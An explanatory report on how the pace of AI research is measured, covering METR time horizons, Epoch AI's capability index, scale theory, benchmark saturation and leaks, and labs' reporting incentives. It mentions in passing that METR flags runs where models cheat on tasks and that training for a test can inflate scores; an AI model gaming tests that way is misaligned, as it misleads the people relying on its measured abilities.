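# Measuring the pace of AI research, and why researchers struggle to judge their own rate of progress

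## What a rate of research progress is

The pace of AI research is the speed at which researchers, with growing help from AI systems, find ways to build more capable AI. Several groups try to measure it. The companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, track their own progress. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests those models from outside and sometimes examines the companies' internal data. The research group Epoch AI tracks prices, spending and test scores across the industry. All of them find fast progress, but their estimates differ several-fold, and much of the difference comes from what each group chose to measure.

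Three reports from the autumn of 2026, for example, each measured something different. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete about half the time. That length doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows roughly tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye calculated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that a single score summarising the abilities of Anthropic's models has lately risen about 1.9 times as fast as before.

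All three figures can be true at once, but they can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Ten is the factor by which a length of time grows in a year. Thirteen is the factor by which the price of a fixed level of ability falls. The 1.9 is one speed divided by an earlier speed, not growth per year, so it doesn't show whether the earlier speed was high or low.

### Level, rate and acceleration

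A level is how capable models are at one moment. A rate is how much the level changes in a given time. Acceleration is a rise in the rate itself. Suppose that three laboratories each score their best model once a year, in points on some scale (the numbers are invented):

| Laboratory | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Points gained each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
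| B | 100 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| C | 100 | 105 | 115 | 120 | 125 | 5, 10, 5, 5 |

Laboratory A has the highest rate throughout but does not accelerate. Laboratory B does accelerate. From the third year it gains ten points a year instead of five, a research speed-up of 2, but it still finishes fifty points behind A. Laboratory C has one good year and then returns to its old rate. At the end of that year, nobody could have told C's jump from a lasting acceleration, because that required later scores.

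METR's 1.9 is the same kind of number as the one from B's record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) gives another, 7, based on OpenAI's data on its models' error in predicting unseen text. That error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The two figures don't show that OpenAI sped up more than Anthropic did, because there is no way to convert points on an ability score into units of prediction error.

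Analysts sometimes know a rate more accurately than the values used to calculate it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's task lengths to allow for errors in the human working times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every value by the same amount cancels when one divides a later value by an earlier one. An error that grows with task difficulty would not cancel, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one.

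A claim about a rate should also specify whose rate it is, because a group's total can accelerate even if no member does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd split the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (without Google's Gemini) by year and found that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026, although it looks like steady exponential growth on a chart. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

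People can also make the opposite mistake, by treating speedups at different companies as if they compounded. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024 and still being updated after METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic took over the lead, so someone who credits both changes to "the frontier" would wrongly expect it to be moving four times as fast as at the start.

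Such details are easily lost in retelling. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and only on well-specified tasks. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and changes the baseline.

### Four meanings of progress

People use the word "progress" for at least four things, and each has a rate of its own.

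One such rate is the growth of inputs, which include researchers, money and computing power (compute). Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is enormous for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Inputs are relatively easy to count, but they don't measure how much progress a company makes with them.

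Another measure is research output, such as ideas, experiments, code and papers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that the company does eight times as much research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, roughly divides the work between research engineers and research scientists. Engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get compute. Counting code captures much of the engineering but almost none of the science, and even for engineering it measures the amount of code rather than its value.

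Most of the famous charts concern what models can do. Testers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Another measure, pretraining loss, needs no tasks. Developers make a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast body of examples. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that a model learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things, in this second stage, and that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage.

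Even two measures of ability can show different amounts of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gain largely to reinforcement learning.

Effects in the world, such as revenue, jobs and work that someone can use, come last. These can lag well behind test scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

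Researchers have tried to combine some of these meanings into one number. For a pilot survey, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used "effective compute", the factor by which developers would have had to increase an older model's compute, using the methods of its day, to match a newer model. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its methods needed only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Under this definition, a threefold acceleration meant that two years would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The definition's weak point is that it depends on what counts as "the same performance". Pretraining loss doesn't capture the later training stage, and no single benchmark fairly compares models of very different ability. METR resorted to an imagined panel of experts who would judge the models' economic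 value.

The survey also shows how much the third meaning differs from the fourth. METR asked eight forecasters who specialise in AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions, how likely extreme events were, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The specialists' median probabilities were above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold acceleration raised the figures but did not close the gap. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people who agreed on how fast models improve would still disagree a lot about the consequences.

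### Judging the pace from inside

Researchers have trouble judging how fast their own research is going, for reasons that have little to do with competence.

It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research because no equivalent company works without AI to serve as a control group, as untreated patients do in a drug trial. An investigator can compare Anthropic only with its own past, and other things have changed since then, including its computing power and training methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But its estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is tentative, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got its large gain from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

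A company can instead ask its staff to imagine the missing comparison. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

As models improve, existing tests become too easy, so testers have to write new tasks, and part of any change in the trend may then come from those tasks. If testers keep the old tasks, their estimates become less precise. For one model of early 2026, METR estimated a task length of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this wide range to a nearly exhausted benchmark. Joel Becker of METR admitted to being "increasingly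 nervous" about such measurements in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). Researchers' own work also changes. Someone who now hands the coding to an AI agent does different work from two years ago, so it is hard to say what they have become faster at.

Results also arrive long after the work that produced them. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous gw, uses this delay to explain the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw argues, and then released a model around March 2026 that its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. If so, the chart shows when the results were released rather than when the discoveries were made, and the research may have gone at an even pace throughout. gw presents this as the default explanation, not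 as something known. It can be tested, since the fast decline in loss should fade once the backlog of research is used up, as it did for laboratory C in the table.

Companies also have a stake in how fast their research appears to be. Looking fast helps a company raise money, but a company whose own safety rules take effect at a certain speed has a reason to stay below it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up its researchers got from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". This need not be bad faith, since the private central estimate was also just under two, but Anthropic chose to leave the possibility of a higher figure out of the public version. It also had the right to black out parts of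 METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

But insiders have one large advantage, which is that they see things nobody else does. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often work with a new model before its release, so the public record lags behind what they know. This delay can change the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump and otherwise kept its old rate. When the unreleased models are included, that reading no longer holds and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Insiders also know about failed experiments, which seldom turn into a paper or a product. An outsider who sees only the successes cannot tell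 whether researchers are having better ideas or just trying more of them.

Decisions now depend on how the rate of research progress is defined. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed the company's early-warning mark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

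Several forecasters also revised their dates for very advanced AI after METR's report, and Mowshowitz (2026) collects examples in *Quickly, There's No Time*. More data may not lead forecasters to agree. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect a take-off and experts who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both groups can see the same new measurement and keep their views.

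## Why a rate needs a scale with equal steps

METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is one gain in points divided by another. The division makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of ability near the top of the scale as further down. People disagree about whether this is true of any measure of AI.

### Order, distance and multiples

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the runner in second place beat the runner in third, but not whether the gap was a tenth of a second or ten minutes. An interval scale adds equal steps, so warming from 10 to 20 °C is the same amount of warming as from 30 to 40 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Multiples need a ratio scale, such as kilograms, seconds or kelvins, which has a true zero as well as equal steps.

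A claim about acceleration compares one gain with another, so it needs an interval scale, one with equal steps. It doesn't need a true zero, because moving the zero leaves every gain unchanged. The size of the unit doesn't matter either. If a room warms twice as fast after noon as before, it does so in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. An ordinal scale isn't enough, because stretching or squeezing parts of it keeps the order but can change which gain is larger.

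The first row below shows invented scores that rise by ten a year. The second row squares each score and divides by ten, which stretches the top of the scale. The third multiplies each score by ten and takes the square root, which squeezes the top.

| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gained each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
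| Stretched | 10 | 40 | 90 | 160 | 250 | 30, 50, 70, 90 |
| Squeezed | 10 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 4.1, 3.2, 2.7, 2.4 |

All three rows put the five models in the same order, but progress is steady in the first, triples its pace in the second and slows down in the third. Someone who trusts only the order has no reason to prefer one row over another. Let C be true ability at time t and let f(C) be the score, where f is any function that always rises. The score then grows at the rate f′(C) × dC/dt. Either a bend in f or a change in the pace of true ability can change that product, so we can't tell from the scores alone which one did.

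### A trustworthy order and doubtful distances

Lewis (2026) applies this to AI in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lewis argues that anyone who says AI progress is speeding up, slowing down or making a big leap is comparing the sizes of gains, and so needs a scale with equal steps. Lewis also argues that existing measures of AI give a fairly trustworthy order, but that nobody has shown their steps are equal. If both claims are right, those measures can't establish by themselves that progress has sped up or slowed down.

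The first premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the second. A test score is only indirectly related to what people want to know. It reflects a narrower skill, such as answering maths questions, which is related in turn to being good at maths. Loose links are enough to rank students, so one who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four. But the scores don't show that the first student is 50% better at maths, because that would require both links to be almost as strict as a law of physics. Sometimes the links are that strict, as in sprinting, where a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Speed also helps footballers, but running 10% faster doesn't make a footballer 10% better.

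*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar case with FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A new model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. It may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems, and the chart would look the same in both cases. The post also questions whether scores can always rank systems. One system might solve about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest set, while another solves 60% and 5%. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest set deserves.

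The conclusion is a bit weaker than it sounds, as Lewis partly concedes, because people can often rank gaps without a unit. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger. An observer might recognise a very large change in the pace of AI in the same way, but this kind of judgement isn't precise enough to tell a speed-up of 1.9 from one of 1.5.

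### How a capability index is fitted

Capability indexes are the most serious attempt to get equal steps out of benchmark scores. The method behind Epoch AI's index, the ECI, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They adapted it from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The whole model is one line:

score = σ(α(C − D))

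C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Inverting the curve converts a score into the distance between a model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is about two units above the difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is about one unit below it. Going from 27% to 88% is therefore a gain of about three units, while going from 27% to 50% is a gain of about one.

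This is also how the index compares models that never took the same test. Suppose model P scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. P's ability is then two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. Model Q has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, which means its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is one unit above P's. The formula then predicts that Q would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

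Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so a computer looks for the values of C, D and α that bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual scores overall. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the full table, to estimate 253 free parameters. The fit uses no release dates or training compute data, so nothing in the method required frontier capability to rise over time. The estimates still showed it rising in a roughly straight line, which counts in the method's favour.

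Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have the same difficulty, but raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same rise in raw score can represent very different gains in capability, even if the index is exactly right.

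The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does halving every C and D while doubling the slopes. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, whereas the 2025 paper put GPT-5 at 2.65. Calling GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would therefore be meaningless. But we can still tell whether progress is accelerating, just as we can tell from Celsius readings whether the room is warming faster than before.

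Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims that the index has equal steps. In theory, it says, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means faster or slower progress. But on a fit in the paper that included older models, GPT-4 was 0.61 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 was 0.99 units above GPT-4, even though many people were less impressed by the second jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 dulled the impression, or that sparse data made the older scores unreliable. Either could be true, but if impressiveness is the standard, the index hasn't yet met it in this case.

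### What the choice of curve decides

The formula gets its equal steps from σ. Epoch AI chose the logistic curve because it is conventional and scores do tend to follow an S-shape, but other curves have that shape too. One is the normal curve, the running total of the familiar bell curve. A cruder option is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Here is what each makes of two gains on the same benchmark:

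| Curve | From 50% to 73% | From 95% to 99% | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Each row uses different units, so only the last column can be compared across rows. The final four percentage points count for much more than the earlier 23 on a logistic curve, slightly more on a normal curve, and about a sixth as much on a straight line.

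Ho and colleagues fitted both the logistic curve and the clipped straight line to the scores. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the clipped line 86.8%, and both did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit, so these results don't show which curve is right. This is only a partial defence of the index. A good fit evidently doesn't depend on choosing one particular curve, but the two curves imply different step sizes, so a good fit is no evidence that the steps are equal.

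The choice of curve has a limited effect in practice, because the curves disagree mainly near the floor and the ceiling. The step from 60% to 70% is 1.09 times as large as the step from 50% to 60% on the logistic curve, 1.07 times as large on the normal curve and the same size on the straight line. With dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty, most models will have some scores in this middle region, and Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Lewis therefore considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. It may change the gap between two neighbouring models, but the broad upward trend should remain, and Lewis expects the acceleration that the index shows in 2024 to remain too.

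Two indexes can correlate strongly and still show different rates of progress. The steady and stretched rows in the first table correlate at 0.98, yet one of them triples its pace. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built a capability measure from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions. That is good evidence that the two measures rank models in a similar order, but weak evidence that the distances between models are similar. The paper's growth rates are better evidence, since the frontier rose by 1.24 standard deviations a year on its own measure and by 1.16 on the ECI. These average rates are close, but an average over the whole period can't show whether the rate changed along the way.

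*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, replaced the ECI with two other scales, and the two results it checked this way kept their sign. This again supports conclusions about direction, which only need a scale that ranks models in order.

### Tests that change along with the models

Lewis's more serious objection is that people choose the benchmarks for each generation of models with that generation in mind. A test that every model fails, or that every model aces, doesn't show which models are better, so test makers design tests that separate current models. Epoch AI likewise looks for benchmarks that models have not yet saturated.

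Suppose that ability rises by one unit every year, but each unit raises the score 1.5 times as much on newer benchmarks as on older ones. An analyst who missed this difference in slope would report a 50% acceleration that never happened. The index estimates a slope for every benchmark to avoid this error, but this works only if the curve relating ability to score is the same for all benchmarks, apart from being shifted and stretched. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way. If the curve may differ freely from one benchmark to the next, the scores determine only how abilities rank, not how far apart they are.

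There is some evidence that unequal steps matter here. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep when the fit omits a technical penalty that holds the slopes down. The index also speeds up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. For true ability to have risen steadily, the scale would need a large distortion, with a unit in its upper part worth only about half a unit lower down. Steeper slopes alone wouldn't cause this, because the fit already allows for them. Only what the shared curve fails to absorb could create a false acceleration. Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive". The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also appeared in 2024, so the timing is also consistent with a real acceleration.

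In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), WeirdML was the only one of four measures that showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no joins between older and newer tests, and we would expect this result if the joins produced the acceleration in the other measures. But WeirdML also gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. Either the absence of joins or these limitations could explain the result.

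To test whether the index depends on particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times and refitted the index each time. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks drives the trend. The test would not detect a bias common to all the recent benchmarks, though, because a random selection keeps roughly the same mix of old and new. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* raises the same concern, noting that twenty benchmarks that show the same trend might amount to three independent data points.

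A more demanding test would place each model using only benchmarks older than the model. A reader raised this with Lewis, who guessed that the acceleration would weaken only mildly. Lewis wouldn't count a mild weakening as confirmation, but would consider it much stronger evidence if the acceleration vanished under a different curve.

The mix of subjects tested can also shift. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. If benchmark makers add many hard programming tests, models good at programming will rise on the index, partly because its measure of "general" capability now gives programming more weight. New results can also change old scores, because all the models are fitted jointly.

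A single axis works least well when it has to rank people alongside models. Most people do nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the opposite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) points out that no single ranking can produce both results, and uses four axes instead, including one for abstract puzzles and one for scientific knowledge. The new version predicted left-out scores much better. But scores filled only 6% of its table, and repeated runs settled on different axes until the researchers added two assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The other was that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. The second assumption is a problem for measuring pace because it builds in some of the progress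 beforehand, which the original index doesn't do.

### What win rates measure

Chess offers a different route to equal steps. An Elo rating summarises a player's results against other players, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance of a win:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The steps are equal because a 100-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor anywhere on the scale. Raising 10 to the power S/400, where S is a player's rating, gives the player's strength on a ratio scale, and doubling that strength doubles the odds against every opponent. Public leaderboards such as LMArena rate AI models this way, using people's votes on which of two answers is better.

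A win-rate scale can show acceleration if the claim is about winning. If each year's best model used to beat the previous one by 100 points and now beats it by 200, its odds of winning have risen from about 1.8:1 to 3.2:1. But the scale can't show how much better the winner's work is. A runner who is always a tenth of a second faster wins every race, and the rating gap keeps growing although neither runner changes speed. The best chess programs never lose to people, and Lewis notes that we might still hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. This hardly matters for a game, since being good at chess mostly means winning at chess, but most work has no opponent.

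A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* proposed turning all benchmarks into an Elo system, in which the model with the higher score wins. This produces clear units but ignores the margins. A model that beats its rival by one point on every benchmark would get the same rating as one that beats it by forty.

The index is similar to Elo, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. If every benchmark had the same slope, one index point would always multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Because the slopes differ, one point raises the odds by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. Using only benchmarks with matching slopes would make the steps equal. But as Lewis observes, they would be equal steps in answering benchmark questions, and how those relate to general ability would be as uncertain as before.

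### Months of progress and natural units

Another reply is to state gains in time instead of points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Seven months is easier to grasp than a number of index points. Whether it avoids the problem of unequal steps depends on the direction of the comparison.

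How far a model is behind can be measured in time without a scale that has equal steps. If a rival to the leader in the first table reaches 30 on the original scale in year 4, it is two years behind, because the leader reached 30 in year 2. This holds on all three scales because it depends only on the order of the scores and their dates. But if the leader's next model scores 70 in year 5, no earlier model has reached that level, so measuring its lead requires extending the trend. At the latest yearly gain on the original scale, the trend would reach 70 in year 6, which puts the model 12 months ahead. The same model is 20 months ahead on the stretched scale and about 9 on the squeezed one. Claims that a new model is months ahead of trend therefore still depend on equal steps.

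These estimates also depend on the choice of tests. *How good is Mythos?* compared Mythos with public models and found it a month or two ahead on average across many benchmarks, about three months ahead on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and on trend or a few weeks ahead in cybersecurity. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* credited Anthropic with half a year or more of normal progress in two months.

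The remaining reply is that some measures come in real units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of these measures, such as the profits that AI agents earn and the task lengths in METR's time horizons. Hours do form a ratio scale, but Lewis shows the problem with also treating them as units of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of about 1.3, which seems a more plausible size for one update.

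Researchers mostly count in doublings. Epoch AI took logarithms of the time horizons before looking for acceleration, so exponential growth on that chart would mean growth far steeper than exponential in hours. Ho and colleagues found that their index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The index's straight line and the time horizons' steep curve therefore largely show the same progress on different scales.

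Researchers can measure change in real units, such as hours, dollars, compute or prediction error, without a theory of ability. This is enough to answer some narrower questions. For example, if the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every few months, someone who wants to know how soon AI could take over a week-long project can estimate this directly from the hours, as long as the project resembles the tasks in the test.

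## What benchmarks and time horizons record

Better research raises benchmark scores, but so do other things, some of which change over a benchmark's life. A chart of scores can therefore bend upwards or flatten even when the pace of research stays the same.

### Floors and ceilings

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how AI models went from near-chance scores to near the practical maximum on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam on subjects from history to astronomy. Guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating.

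MMLU scores rose quickly until 2023 and then almost stopped rising, but AI models kept improving. Over roughly the two years in which MMLU scores rose by less than four points, the best models went from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 110 minutes with o3 on METR's measure of task length. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

At a benchmark's floor, where nearly every question is too hard, models can improve a lot without scoring much higher. Their scores then rise quickly once their ability reaches the range that the test covers. So a single benchmark tends to show slow, then fast, then slow progress, even if ability rises steadily. Because test makers keep replacing old benchmarks, people can nearly always find one in its steep middle part to cite as evidence of acceleration.

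### Leaks, practice and cheap marking

Test material can leak into training data, and a model that has read a solution may be able to repeat it without being able to solve a similar problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin raises this concern about HCAST, which supplied most of METR's longer tasks. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from HCAST. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

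How much this distorts the measured pace depends on when the solutions leaked. If every model was trained on the same solutions, all the scores are too high, but the gains between models may be about right. If the solutions went online in 2024, only later models could have been trained on them, and part of their lead over older models comes from memorization.

Developers can also train for a test without any leak, by giving a model thousands of practice tasks of the same kind. The model does get better at those tasks, but the gain may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI warns in its study of acceleration that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have explicitly targeted, and that other skills may not have sped up as much.

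Test makers and AI developers both favor programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which makes tests easy to mark and rewards easy to compute in reinforcement learning. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program could score every one of METR's original tasks, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. Most benchmark tasks therefore come from the kind of work on which we would expect models to improve fastest. In follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

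### Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law, show how fast recent progress has been. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools, a rise of 66 points in under two years.

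Models now correctly answer most of a set of expert questions that the best models of early 2025 nearly always got wrong. This improvement took much less time than the one on MMLU, where the best score took about three years to rise from 43.9% to 86.4%.

The size of the models' improvement is harder to judge, partly because the starting score was low by design. As Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the exam's makers kept the questions that the best models of the day got wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of a large pool of questions, and a test maker keeps only the questions the first model misses. The first model now scores zero. If the second model's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it scores 60%, although it is no better. Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, so the effect is smaller in practice, but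 some of the early rise on any such test comes from testing models other than the ones used to filter the questions.

Tools also complicate the comparison. A model that can run calculations or look things up has an advantage over one that answers from memory, and a model with web access might find a discussion of the question itself. A score with tools fairly measures what someone can get out of the system today, but comparing it with an earlier score without tools mixes improvement in the underlying model with the benefit of the tools.

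It is unclear even whether progress on the exam sped up. Lee gives the leading score in early April 2026 as 44.7%, from Google's Gemini 3.1. The leading score therefore rose from 8% by about 2.4 points a month for fifteen months, then by about 4.2 points a month until November, or 1.7 times as fast. On the logistic scale that capability indexes use, the same scores give a speed-up of only 1.2 times. If the earlier scores were achieved without tools, tools may also account for some of that speed-up.

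### How METR computes a time horizon

METR designed its time horizon to outlast ordinary benchmarks. Its tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, so one scale can cover both GPT-2 and models released years later. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between two formats takes 56. The other seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

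METR measured how long the tasks take by timing skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks.

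AI models then tried each task about eight times, using software that let them run commands and see the results. A program marked each attempt pass or fail. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark was roughly a human expert's score. To catch cheating, METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

For each model, the researchers then fitted a curve to the results:

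p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that Epoch AI's index uses. β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so p is 50%. This method bases each task's difficulty on human working time, whereas a capability index estimates it from the models' results.

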